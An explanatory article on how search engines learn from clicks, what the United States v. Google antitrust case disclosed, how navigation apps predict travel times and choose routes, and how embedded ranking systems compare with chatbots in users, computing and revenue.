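Paid graders can rate results for only a small share of queries, but users click on results for nearly all of them. In slides from April 2015, later used as a trial exhibit, Google (2023) described a "Priors algorithm" that ranks options by how many people chose each one. Google called it one of the strongest signals for much of its search and advertising ranking.

Raw click counts are misleading because people start at the top of the results and often stop early. Suppose everyone sees result A and 20% click it, while only 40% see result B, which is further down, and 12% of all users click it. B is better liked, since 30% of the people who saw it clicked it (12 ÷ 40), but a model trained on raw clicks would leave A on top, where it would keep getting more clicks.

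The usual correction for position divides the share of users who click a result by the share who see it. If 40% of users see a result, each click on it counts 2.5 times (1 ÷ 0.4) in training. Engineers can estimate what share of users see each position by randomly swapping results for a small group of users.

The correction has its own problems. If only 1% of users look at a position, each click there counts 100 times, so a few accidental clicks can make a poor page look excellent. The correction also works only if people judge a result the same way wherever it appears. If some users click the first link because they trust the search engine, 20% is too high an estimate of A's appeal.

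Another approach uses the results that people skip. If the knitter passes over the second and third links and clicks the fourth, the fourth probably looked better than either. *Learning to Rank* (Max Planck Institute for Informatics, 2014) cites a user study in which preferences inferred this way were less biased than click counts and agreed moderately with people's explicit judgements. RankNet can learn directly from these preferences because it needs only pairs, not grades.

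Clicks are an imperfect target even when well corrected. A misleading headline can attract clicks from people who then leave disappointed, and a website's owner can pay for fake ones. For these reasons, Google avoids simply predicting clicks, according to the same Justice Department exhibit that discusses DeepRank.

### What United States v. Google disclosed

Much of what outsiders know about Google's use of clicks comes from the antitrust case that the Justice Department and 11 states filed in October 2020. In August 2024, the court ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search text advertising. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and carriers to make it the default search engine. The court found that these contracts brought Google far more queries than its rivals could get, and so more data for improving its results.

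Trial exhibits show that Google's staff thought of search in a similar way. In one set of slides, Google told employees that an engine that only scores pages and displays them "won't work very well", because it also needs information from users, whose actions "teach us about the world". In an internal talk, Google (2023) said that a great many of its ranking systems, including RankBrain, RankEmbed and DeepRank, depended on logs. Google had already announced those three systems by name, so the trial mainly added detail about the data behind them.

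Navboost, one of the largest users of that data, records how often people clicked each result for each query. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, testified that it is "not a machine-learning system" but "just a big table", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*. The table has no weights to adjust. A related system called Glue covers everything else on the results page, such as maps and images, and its data include the user's location, device type and how long the pointer hovered over a link.

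Google's Navboost uses 13 months of clicks from around the world. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to receive as much data. Google therefore collects roughly 16 times as much data as Bing each month.

A table of past clicks helps little with queries nobody has typed before. RankEmbed handles such queries better because its embeddings let it apply what it learned from "yarn for sale" to "where to buy undyed wool". Nayak testified that a later version, RankEmbedBERT, was particularly helpful for rare queries. Google trains RankEmbed on raters' scores and a sample from 70 days of search logs, though the published opinion redacts the sample's size.

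RankEmbed also complicates the argument that Google leads because it has more data. It gave better results than earlier ranking models while training on a hundredth as much data, so a rival with fewer clicks might catch up by building a better model. But even a hundredth of Google's data may be more than a small competitor has, and the court concluded that models trained on the RankEmbed data had added to Google's lead.

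In September 2025, the court ordered Google to give qualified competitors at least two releases of the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed. Google can keep the models and signals private. It can also keep its Chrome browser and continue to pay for placement, as long as the contracts are not exclusive. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) filed its judgment on 5 December.

Both sides appealed. The enforcers wanted to keep the verdict but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, July 2026). In October, Google asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as 9 December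 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), so the appeal was still undecided at the start of that month.

The order also requires Google to disclose data from its index, including when it first found each page, when it last crawled it, and the page's spam score. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*, Google objects that this would show competitors which pages it considers important and help spammers work out its methods.

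### Written answers on top of the ranking

Since 2024, Google has shown an AI Overview, a short written answer, above the links for some searches. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google runs the search as usual, and a version of its Gemini language model then summarises the results. Google trains that version further to write in the right format. It shows an overview only when its systems predict that the overview will be accurate and will improve the page.

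Google added AI Mode in 2025 for exploring a subject in more depth. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says people ask longer questions there than in ordinary search.

A language model needs search results partly because it doesn't know about events after its training data ends. The court's example is a model trained on data up to October 2024, which could not answer questions about Taylor Swift's engagement in 2025. Retraining takes weeks or months. Language models also make things up, especially about obscure subjects.

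Companies reduce both problems by "grounding" the model, or giving it outside information to base its answer on. In the most common method, retrieval-augmented generation, software turns the user's question into a search query, retrieves relevant pages or passages, and gives them to the model along with the question.

Google grounds its Gemini models with a system called FastSearch, which uses RankEmbed signals to produce a short ranked list. FastSearch is quicker than a full Google search because it retrieves fewer pages, but its results are not as good. Gemini's answer therefore depends on a model that the user never interacts with. If FastSearch misses the best yarn shop in town, Gemini is unlikely to recommend it.

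Other companies' chatbots work similarly. Microsoft's Copilot writes a query, sends it to Bing and reads the results. A Microsoft witness testified that Copilot "relies heavily" on Bing's ranking. OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results so that ChatGPT could base its answers on them, but Google declined. Problems with the quality of outside search providers then led OpenAI to build its own index.

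The effect of better ranking on the written answers is less certain. The court found no evidence that Google's larger store of click data had made its AI answers better than its competitors', and the Gemini app had no distinct advantage in factual accuracy. Google does not use click data to train the basic Gemini models. It considered doing so but decided the benefit was not worth the cost.

AI Overviews may also change the data that ranking systems learn from. Some evidence in the case suggests that people click ordinary links less when features like AI Overviews appear, though pages cited in an overview get more clicks than they would as ordinary links. Fewer clicks on the other links would leave Google with less information about which of them people prefer. But Google testified that searches in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% since it introduced AI Overviews. Other changes over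 that period could explain some or all of the rise.

### Chat compared with a search form

In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) tested whether people find better things by chatting, using live events in New York City. They copied about 4,000 listings from Ticketmaster and asked 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to find the event they would most like to attend. They randomly assigned each participant to use a form with menus and a search box, a chat window, or both.

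Allu and Kagan measured how much people valued their chosen event by offering them a series of choices between a ticket and a sum of money, from $0 to $50. One in 20 participants received what they had picked in one of these choices, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

| Average result | Form | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
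| Satisfaction with the event (1–7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Types of event searched (out of 3) | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the listings | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |

People who had only the chat window took longer and were less satisfied than those who had only the form or both tools. They also valued their events less than people who had both, but the $2.96 gap between the chat-only and form-only groups could easily be due to chance. Adding chat to the form made no clear difference.

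Chat did worse mainly among the 35% of participants who had no particular event in mind. In this group, chat users valued their choices about $16 less than form users did. People looking for a specific artist or team did about as well with any of the three tools.

This is probably because the form's menu showed what was available, while chat users had to guess. One chat user asked for "food related events", although the listings covered only music, sports, and arts and theatre. Chat users also spent more than a third of their time typing and waiting, and they chose one of the first ten events they saw more often than form users did.

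Neither tool had learned from clicks, so the experiment didn't test chat against a search engine like Google's. The form matched exact text and listed events by date. The chat system used embeddings to list the events closest to the user's words, but for a request like "something fun this weekend", that order is a poor guide to which event the person would enjoy.

Allu and Kagan also tested three language models behind the chat window, one older and two that were new at the time. All three received the same retrieved events and differed only in how they worded the reply. Allu and Kagan found no significant difference between the models on any measure, but with only about 50 people per model, they could have missed a modest difference.

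## How navigation apps predict travel times and choose routes

Unlike a search engine, which ranks pages that already exist, a navigation app has to generate possible routes before it can rank them, because nobody keeps a list of every way to drive between two places. It generates them with a path-search algorithm from the 1950s that involves no machine learning. The app uses machine learning to estimate the numbers that go into the search, such as how long each piece of road will take and how willing drivers are to use it.

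### Learned and unlearned parts

*Scaling Real-Time Traffic Forecasting with a Graph-Aware Transformer* (Cirit, Luthra and Agrawal, 2026) describes the system at the ride-hailing company Uber. Software first matches the locations from drivers' phones to roads on a map. A learned model then forecasts how long each road segment will take to cross, and a search algorithm uses these forecasts to find the fastest route. Adding up the forecasts along that route gives a rough estimated time of arrival, which a second learned model corrects.

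In Google's 2020 system, a learned model predicted travel times and the app ranked routes by estimated time of arrival, according to Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind (2020). *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amap, a Chinese navigation app owned by Alibaba, has also ranked candidate routes with LambdaMART, the method that won Yahoo's search contest.

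### Finding the cheapest path

To find a route, a navigation app treats the road map as a graph, meaning a set of points joined by links. Each link has a weight, such as its travel time. Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 algorithm starts at the origin and repeatedly fixes the quickest route to the nearest remaining point, then checks whether going through that point gives a quicker way to its neighbours.

Suppose a driver can reach junction P in 4 minutes and junction Q in 6. The algorithm settles P first, which means it treats 4 minutes as final. If the road from P to Q takes 1 minute, the best time to Q drops to 5. The search ends when the algorithm settles the destination. It can't find a quicker way to a settled junction later as long as no road has a negative travel time, so engineers who use learned travel times have to stop their models from producing negative ones.

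Dijkstra's algorithm searches outward in every direction, which is slow on a large map. A later method called A* steers the search towards the destination. Amap divides its map into nested cells and calculates the best routes across each cell in advance, so a search can cross a whole cell in one step. Zhao and colleagues report that this method is 100 to 1,000 times as fast as plain Dijkstra. When traffic changes, the software has to recalculate these routes but can keep the same cells.

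These methods find the route with the lowest total score under the scoring they are given, so a poor recommendation usually comes from the scoring or the map. Engineers can set the scoring by hand. Amap's "avoid congestion" formula adds 1 point for each metre, 14 for each second of travel in live traffic, 114 for each traffic light and 646 for each turn. A turn therefore counts as much as 46 seconds of travel time, compared with about 3 seconds in the formula for the fastest route on clear roads.

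### From phone locations to speeds

Uber receives a location from each trip about every 4 seconds and maps it onto a network of around 100 million road segments. If a phone takes 8 seconds to cross an 80-metre segment, its speed is 10 metres a second, or 36 km/h.

An average of such speeds can mislead in places like the approach to a motorway exit, where through traffic may be moving freely while the cars leaving the motorway queue. In these places, Derrow-Pinion and colleagues used the speeds of vehicles making the same turn as the route. Carpool lanes pose a similar problem, because it is hard to tell which past trips used them. Google Research's *How we created HOV-specific ETAs in Google Maps* describes a classifier that infers which trips did, so that Google can train ETA models for those lanes.

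Quiet roads often have too few phones to measure traffic reliably. If only two phones cross a segment and one of them stops at a red light, their average speed is a poor measure of the traffic. *Spatial-Temporal Generative AI for Traffic Flow Estimation with Sparse Data* (2024) shows that speeds based on few vehicles fluctuate around the true value and are sometimes missing. Software can reconstruct them from nearby roads and earlier readings, as in the Copenhagen test. Researchers can check such methods on *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset* (2026), which has complete vehicle tracks. In one example, they reconstructed the speeds along a road from only 5% of the tracks.

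Uber gives its forecasting model several traffic summaries for each road segment. These cover the segment alone, the surrounding roads or the wider region, and range from the last hour to long-term averages. The model learns to rely on the segment's own recent traffic where there is enough of it and on the broader summaries elsewhere. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues report that Google used simpler models for rarely travelled segments.

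### Why the app may recommend the route that looks slower

Live traffic speeds are less useful for parts of a route that a driver will reach later. Google gives the example of a Californian freeway where traffic typically moves at 65 mph early in the morning but at 15 to 20 mph in the late afternoon. Google therefore relies more on historical patterns for the distant parts of a long route.

Suppose the knitter has two routes to the yarn shop. At current speeds, route A takes 18 minutes and route B takes 21. Congestion is building on A, though, and the app has forecasts for three stretches of it:

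| Stretch of route A | Minutes if entered now | If entered in 10 minutes | If entered in 20 minutes | When the knitter gets there | Predicted minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 6 | 6 | Now | 5 |
| Second | 7 | 11 | 13 | After 5 minutes | 9 |
| Third | 6 | 8 | 13 | After 14 minutes | 10 |
| Total | 18 | | | | 24 |

The knitter reaches the second stretch after 5 minutes, halfway between the times of the first two forecasts, so the app predicts that this stretch will take 9 minutes, halfway between the forecasts of 7 and 11. The knitter then reaches the third stretch after 14 minutes, and the same kind of calculation gives 10 minutes for it. Route A should therefore take 24 minutes. Route B has steady traffic and should still take 21, so the app recommends B even though it looks slower now.

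Derrow-Pinion and colleagues used this method at Google, with forecasts for 0, 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes ahead.

### Google's graph neural network

Google's earlier system used linear regression to predict the travel time for each road segment separately, then added up the results. This method didn't account for conditions on neighbouring segments, and small errors could accumulate along a route.

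Derrow-Pinion and colleagues instead grouped about 20 connected segments into a "supersegment", typically one to two kilometres long, and predicted its travel time as a whole. They used a graph neural network, which gives each segment a list of numbers describing its traffic and updates each list using the lists of connected segments. After two rounds of updates, a slowdown on one segment can affect the prediction for others nearby. The final step turns the lists into a travel time, with a separate model for each of the five forecast times.

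The researchers compared the network with current speeds, historical averages and DeepSets, a neural network that receives the same segments but not how they connect. The table shows the typical error in seconds for a supersegment in New York, measured by root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors.

| Method | Forecast for now | Forecast for an hour ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Current speeds | 42.3 | 69.6 |
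| Historical averages | 48.0 | 51.8 |
| DeepSets | 37.3 | 46.7 |
| Graph neural network | 36.8 | 46.6 |

Predictions based on current speeds were more accurate than historical averages for a trip starting now, but much less accurate an hour ahead. Two neural networks, DeepSets and a graph network, beat both methods at either time. Only the graph network uses information about how the roads connect, and this added little, since DeepSets came within half a second of it. On complete trips in New York during one week of January 2021, the typical error was 130 seconds with current speeds, 119.8 with DeepSets and 118.6 with the graph network.

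The best-known result is that the new system cut bad ETAs in Sydney by more than 40% compared with Google's old production system. A bad ETA is one that misses the actual travel time by more than a threshold, which the paper does not give. The old system is missing from the table, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the graph.

Google stored recent predictions for about a million supersegments and looked them up when a driver asked for a route, because running the network for every request would have been too slow. Using predictions up to two minutes old caused no measurable loss of accuracy.

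### Uber's correction and its new forecasts

An ETA can be wrong even when the predicted speeds are right, because a driver may take another route or spend time looking for a parking space. *DeeprETA* (Hu, Binaykiya and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to predict the difference between the routing engine's ETA and the actual time. If the engine predicts 12 minutes for a delivery and similar deliveries take 14, the model learns to add about 2 minutes.

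The model's inputs include the time, the start and end points, current and past speeds, and whether the trip is a ride or a delivery. Engineers can penalize underestimates more than overestimates during training, since arriving late usually matters more than arriving early.

The team trained the model on about 1.4 billion requests from the autumn of 2021. On later trips, its average error was 7.8% lower than the routing engine's. Uber's existing correction, a group of decision-tree models, reduced the error by 5.1%. In a two-week "shadow" test, the new model made predictions on live requests alongside the decision trees without affecting the service. Its average error was 2.7% lower than theirs for rides and 2.9% lower for deliveries.

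In May 2026, Uber described a replacement for the traffic forecasts that this correction adjusts. The new model, DeepETT, predicts crossing times up to three hours ahead and makes about 2 million forecasts a second. It is a transformer, the type of neural network used in most large language models. Uber considered training it together with the route search but decided rebuilding the search would be too risky.

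DeepETT explained only about 30% of the variation in travel times for single segments, but about 85% for whole trips. Much of the variation on one segment comes from chance events, such as meeting a red light, and their effects partly cancel out over a trip. If 100 segments have independent random errors of 5 seconds each, the typical error for the trip is 50 seconds (5 × √100), not 500. Consistent errors do not cancel, so predicting each of the 100 segments half a second too short also makes the trip prediction 50 seconds too short.

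When Uber retrained its ETA correction on the better forecasts, the final ETAs unexpectedly got worse. DeepETT's calibration kept drifting in the week after each retraining, in different directions in different cities. Uber fixed this by continually comparing forecasts with recent crossing times and correcting the difference.

Cirit and colleagues report that DeepETT improved ETA accuracy for long trips by 6% and reduced navigation defects by 2.73% in a worldwide A/B test. They estimate that it adds $100 million a year in gross bookings, the total that customers pay before drivers take their share. Their post gives no margins of error.

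### Learning which routes drivers prefer

Drivers often don't take the fastest route. Barnes and colleagues (2023) found in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* that drivers took exactly the route with the shortest predicted time in only 38.9% of cases. Adding hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised the match rate to 42.8%, the baseline for their learned model.

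Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions that earn rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards that would explain observed actions. In navigation, the reward for using a road segment is the negative of its penalty. The model predicts how drivers would travel under its current penalties and compares this with what they did. Training lowers the penalty for segments that drivers used more than predicted and raises it for those they used less. As with the click model, the corrections cancel out once predictions and behaviour agree on average.

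Comparing all routes at every step is slow, while considering only the best-scoring one works poorly when drivers' choices are inconsistent. Barnes and colleagues compared many routes for the first ten steps, then assumed that the driver would follow the best-scoring one. This method was more accurate than comparing many routes at every step, and it trained 70% faster.

The model was trained on 110 million trips and had a separate adjustable weight for every link, about 360 million in total. The share of recommended routes that exactly matched the actual route rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. The paper's headline figure of 15.9% is the relative increase. An exact match is a strict test, since a detour of one block counts as a failure. The average overlap between the recommended and actual routes rose less, from 69% to 72%.

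Most of the gain seems to have come from the detailed weights. In nine test areas, the new training method reached 45.5% with a simple scoring formula and 50.3% with the detailed one, while an older method reached 50.1% with the detailed formula. The detailed weights can also correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed, and the model learned to lower the road's penalty.

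Once trained, the model calculates and stores a weight for every link, and an ordinary path search uses these weights. Barnes and colleagues used fixed travel times based on past traffic because engineering constraints kept them from adding the graph network's forecasts.

The trips came from people navigating with Google Maps, so some of the "preferences" were probably Google's own earlier recommendations. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection to learning from drivers' routes in general. They say over 95% of users follow the top recommendation, but in their own live test drivers deviated from it on 35% to 39% of trips. They do not explain the difference.

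They instead define a preference explicitly, such as the least congestion on a route that takes no more than 1.2 times the minimum time and distance. The model then learns costs that lead the search to such routes. The paper appeared in September 2026 but uses data from 2020. In a three-day A/B test, a simpler version that only re-ranked existing routes reduced deviations from 36.1% to 35.3% in Beijing and from 38.9% to 38.2% in Shanghai. That version was also trained to reduce deviations, so it still depended partly on drivers' willingness to follow the app.

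Amap has since deployed a system that personalizes the weights used to choose routes. *GenMRP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it selects a small part of the road network for each request. A neural network then sets the weight of every link in that part using current traffic, the driver's past routes and the driver's familiarity with each road. Dijkstra's algorithm, run from both ends at once, finds the route with the lowest total weight. To find an alternative, the model recalculates the weights, taking into account which links it has already used. The model learns from the routes that drivers took, so the objection from Zhao and colleagues applies here too.

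Another 2026 system, *SCASRec*, decides which routes to list. In an A/B test in a Chinese navigation app, it showed fewer, less repetitive routes, and the first route listed matched the one the driver took more often.

### Conversational assistants in maps

Google began adding its Gemini assistant to Google Maps navigation in November 2025. Moore (2025), in *Google Maps navigation gets a powerful boost with Gemini*, called it the app's first hands-free, conversational driving experience. Drivers can use their voice to ask for places along their route, check for electric-car chargers or report traffic disruptions. Google extended the assistant to walking and cycling in January 2026 and to CarPlay, Apple's system for car screens, in October, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Now you can chat with Gemini while using Google Maps through CarPlay*.

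In March 2026, Google also introduced Ask Maps, which answers questions such as where to find a floodlit tennis court that evening. It draws on information about more than 300 million places, according to *How we’re reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026). It started in the United States and India, and in August Google announced its expansion to 150 more countries and territories (Bonifacic, 2026, *Now you can chat with Google Maps to order food, reserve hotels*). Later additions include help with planning road trips and searching saved lists (Khorasani, 2026, *New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep*).

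These assistants give people a new way to ask questions, but the app still needs traffic forecasts and a path search. Google's *Gemini in navigation is now available for walking and cycling* (2026) suggests that cyclists ask, "What's my ETA?" The answer presumably comes from the same models that produce the arrival time on the screen, since a language model has no live traffic data of its own. Daniel writes that Google looks for the best route "behind the scenes".

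Gemini also has an embedded role in the app, analysing street-level and aerial photographs to help produce a three-dimensional view with landmarks and road details.

### The route not taken

If the knitter takes route B and arrives after 21 minutes, as predicted, the knitter still cannot tell whether the recommendation was good. Route B saved three minutes if congestion formed on A, but A would have taken only 18 minutes if it didn't, and the drive along B is the same in both cases. Google Maps now shows some of the trade-offs between routes, such as a longer trip with less traffic, but these are still predictions.

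A wrong ETA is easier to notice, because the driver can compare it with the actual arrival time. But the app keeps updating the ETA during the drive. Someone who sets off with an ETA of 10:51 and arrives at 10:56 may see it get later a minute at a time and blame the traffic.

Companies know more than a driver does, because other drivers' phones show how traffic moved on the other route, but a single trip can still be hard to judge. Uber compares two similar trips from a São Paulo airport at 8:10 a.m. The ETA was off by 1.2 minutes on the route chosen with the old forecasts and by 2 seconds on the one chosen with DeepETT. Uber does not give the two travel times, so the example shows which prediction was more accurate for its own route, but not which route was faster.

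Comparing many trips under different routing rules gives better evidence of the rules' effects than one driver's experience. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google changed the weights its routing algorithm gave selected roads in ten American cities on some days and left them alone on others. A driver who takes the same route every day still can't make this comparison.

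## How much embedded systems do

Whether embedded systems do more than chatbots depends on what one counts. Planning one drive can draw on hundreds of traffic forecasts, one for every stretch of road the app considers, while asking ChatGPT for a knitting pattern takes one message. Embedded systems still lead chatbots in people reached, decisions made and revenue, though their lead in users is shrinking. Language models have gained a lot of ground in the amount of computing they use, and a single chatbot task can be worth far more than a single ranking or route.

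### People reached

Meta's apps, including Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, averaged 3.64 billion daily users in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December, including over 100 million paying users, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists Search and Maps among the Google products that had already passed that mark.

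| Service | Users | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's apps | 3.64 billion | Day |
| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion | Week |
| Gemini app | Over 1 billion | Month |
| Google AI Mode | Over 1 billion | Month |
| Google Maps | Over 1 billion | Month |

The figures cover different periods, as the last column shows. Someone who opens an app once a month adds to a monthly count but hardly at all to a daily average, so Meta's lead over the chatbots is larger than it looks. The figure for Maps is a minimum, since it records a milestone the app has already passed.

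The counts also have flaws. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that one person with several accounts, devices or cookies can count as several ChatGPT users, which a study by OpenAI acknowledges. Meta's total counts someone who only sends WhatsApp messages the same as someone who scrolls through Instagram for two hours. None of these figures includes people who see a Google advertisement on a news site without using a Google service that day.

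Chatbots are catching up quickly. Gemini had 650 million monthly users in October 2025, and ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Meta's number of daily users grew by only 3% in a year, partly because it already includes a large share of the world's population.

However, users don't chat with Google's most widely used language-model feature, AI Overviews. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, put its users at over 2.5 billion, more than twice as many as either AI Mode or the Gemini app. Google has since merged AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience, Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. This will make it harder to tell how many people chat with Google and how many just read a summary above the links.

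### Decisions made per day

Google handles over 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day, according to a January 2025 Google figure cited by Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* reports that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025. On these figures, Google handled about 5.5 searches for every ChatGPT prompt.

Many of those prompts had nothing to do with searching. Tech Digest describes a study by OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming, which classified 24% of ChatGPT conversations in July 2025 as information-seeking, up from 14% a year earlier. A much narrower estimate by the marketing researcher Rand Fishkin, in Search Engine Land's *Google is still 210x bigger than ChatGPT in search*, counted only 66 million "search-like" prompts a day. The choice of definition changes the comparison almost fortyfold:

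| What counts as a search on ChatGPT (2025) | Per day | Compared with Google's searches |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | 2.5 billion | 18% |
| Information-seeking prompts, at 24% | 600 million | 4% |
| Fishkin's "search-like" prompts | 66 million | 0.5% |

In November 2026, an OpenAI product manager put ChatGPT's search-like queries at about 20% of Google's, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes a report in the newsletter *Big Technology*. OpenAI counts any request that people would traditionally have taken to a search engine as search-like. Twenty per cent of Google's 2025 volume would be about 2.7 billion queries a day, more than four times the 600 million in the table, though ChatGPT's weekly users had less than doubled. People may be searching more often on ChatGPT, but the broader definition probably explains some of the difference.

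Each search sets off many predictions, so counting searches undercounts decisions. At the rates their engineers reported, Google's click model made at least 8.6 billion predictions a day in 2022, and Uber's traffic model makes about 173 billion. If each prediction counts as a decision, Uber's model makes about 70 decisions for every prompt that ChatGPT received in 2025.

Advertising is probably larger still, but Google's and Meta's quarterly figures show growth, not totals. Google's paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and the cost per click rose 4% (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Meta showed 10% more ads at an average price 14% higher (杨, 2026, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*).

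Meta earned $63.06 billion from advertising that quarter. At an assumed average price of $10 per thousand showings, Meta showed about 69 billion advertisements a day, or 19 for each daily user. At $5, both figures double. The ranking model may score a few thousand candidates to fill each slot, so it would make tens of trillions of predictions a day or more.

Language models can produce numbers of that size too. According to Pichai, Google's models were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute for outside developers in mid-2026, or about 32 trillion a day. Some of those tokens are text the model reads, but each token it writes requires a separate prediction. The number of predictions therefore mostly measures how finely a system divides its work, since a single 400-token answer takes 400 predictions.

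### Computing used

Before chatbots, recommendation dominated AI computing at Facebook. *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation* (2019) measured how a production data centre divided its AI inference, the work of running trained models. Recommendation models, which rank things like news feed posts, took about 79% of the processor cycles spent on inference. Three classes of these models alone took up to 65%. The remaining 21% or so went to other neural networks, including those then common for images and text.

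That figure comes from a company whose main product is a ranked feed. It dates from three years before ChatGPT and excludes the computing used to train the models. It would almost certainly be too high for the industry today. Google's token traffic from developers rose from 16 billion to 22 billion a minute in one quarter, and Pichai said supply could not keep up with demand. Google's cloud revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes to demand for AI infrastructure and services.

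Meta's spending is harder to divide between frontier models and advertising, because its total capital expenditure doesn't show how much went to each. That total was $34.91 billion in the third quarter, more than half its revenue. In the same quarter Meta launched Muse Wonder, which Meta (2026) calls its first frontier model, but it also trains GEM, an advertising model the size of a large language model.

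Even a modest number of chats can use a lot of computing. Suppose a language model uses 50 billion weights for each token it writes. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so a 400-token answer takes 40 trillion operations. If an advertising model needs 10 million operations per candidate and scores 2,000 candidate ads to fill a slot, that takes 20 billion operations. The chat answer takes 2,000 times as many.

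At those sizes, 2.5 billion chatbot answers would need about 70 times as much arithmetic as 69 billion advertising slots. The sizes are assumptions, and if the advertising model needed 100 times as much arithmetic as assumed, advertising would need slightly more in total. Arithmetic is also an incomplete measure, because recommendation models spend much of their time fetching embeddings from memory. The amount of computing indicates what a service costs to run, and that cost can fall sharply without any change for the user. Google cut the cost of an AI Mode response to its lowest level yet in the second quarter of 2026.

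### Revenue

Embedded systems lead chatbots most clearly in revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Google earned $63.35 billion from "Search and other", up 12% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua. Adding Meta's advertising revenue brings the total to about $126 billion for the quarter, or nearly $1.4 billion a day.

OpenAI says it was earning $1 billion a quarter by the end of 2024. The software company Panto puts OpenAI's revenue at over $25 billion a year by February 2026, or a little over $6 billion a quarter, about a tenth of what Google makes from search. An estimate based on subscriber numbers is similar. If 100 million people each paid $20 a month, OpenAI would receive $6 billion a quarter, though some pay less, some pay far more, and businesses pay separately for access to the models.

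Revenue overstates the contribution of embedded machine learning, because Google and Meta would still sell advertisements without it, as GoTo.com did in 1998. The models add the difference between what the companies earn now and what they would earn with a cruder method. In the earlier auction example, that difference was only $12 of the $20 per thousand showings, because a model that could not distinguish between the two advertisers still brought in $8.

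Revenue also leaves out services people get free. Drivers pay nothing to follow a route on Google Maps, and more than nine in ten ChatGPT users pay nothing either. The two kinds of AI are hard to separate here too, since Google's search revenue includes advertising on pages with AI-written answers, and Pichai credits AI with the fastest growth in search queries in five years.

### What chat records reveal

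None of these four measures shows what people use a service for. Chat records can, because users usually write down what they want. Iscenko and colleagues used them in ATLAS, the study of Google's AI products published in July 2026. It covers 14,653,926 interactions from 6 to 19 April with the Gemini app, AI Mode and the free version of the service developers use to access Gemini.

Software first removed personal details and sorted the interactions into work and non-work. Gemini models summarised each interaction, and a clustering tool grouped similar summaries, discarding any group with fewer than 10 users. The software then matched the groups to official American lists of occupations, work tasks and everyday activities. This let Iscenko and colleagues compare what people ask AI about with how they spend their time.

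Over 86% of the conversations took place outside work. Questions about government services and civic duties were almost twenty times as common as you would expect from the time people spend on these matters, and nearly half of medical, legal, financial and government consultations took place outside office hours. At work, the occupations in which people used the products make up about 88% of American employment, but in the typical occupation with any use, people used AI for only 21% of the tasks.

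The study has the usual limits of a company's research on its own products. It used automatic classification, which is less reliable for narrow occupations than for broad groups. A finished conversation also doesn't show that the user saved time or got a correct answer. The estimate that AI could be worth about $100 billion a year to American households assumes an average saving of 30 minutes a week, which the study did not measure.

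OpenAI also publishes usage data that researchers can download. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses a sample of accounts and finds that, six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task.

ATLAS does not do the same for embedded decisions. It leaves out Google Maps and AI Overviews, though Google plans to widen later editions. A similar study of embedded systems would also be harder. The click model's log might record that the knitter saw three yarn advertisements and clicked one, but not whether the knitter wanted a gift, a bargain or a particular shade of green. Researchers would also need to know which advertisements and routes the models rejected, since those are part of the decision.

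### Value per use

Google Search handled 5.5 searches for every ChatGPT prompt in 2025, so ChatGPT did more for its users if the average prompt was worth more than 5.5 searches. Meta shows an estimated 69 billion ads a day, so a prompt would have to be worth about 28 ads for ChatGPT to do more than Meta's advertising. That is a low standard, because showing a slightly worse ad does little harm. If the click model puts the second-best yarn shop first, for example, a knitter loses a few seconds or pays slightly more for wool.

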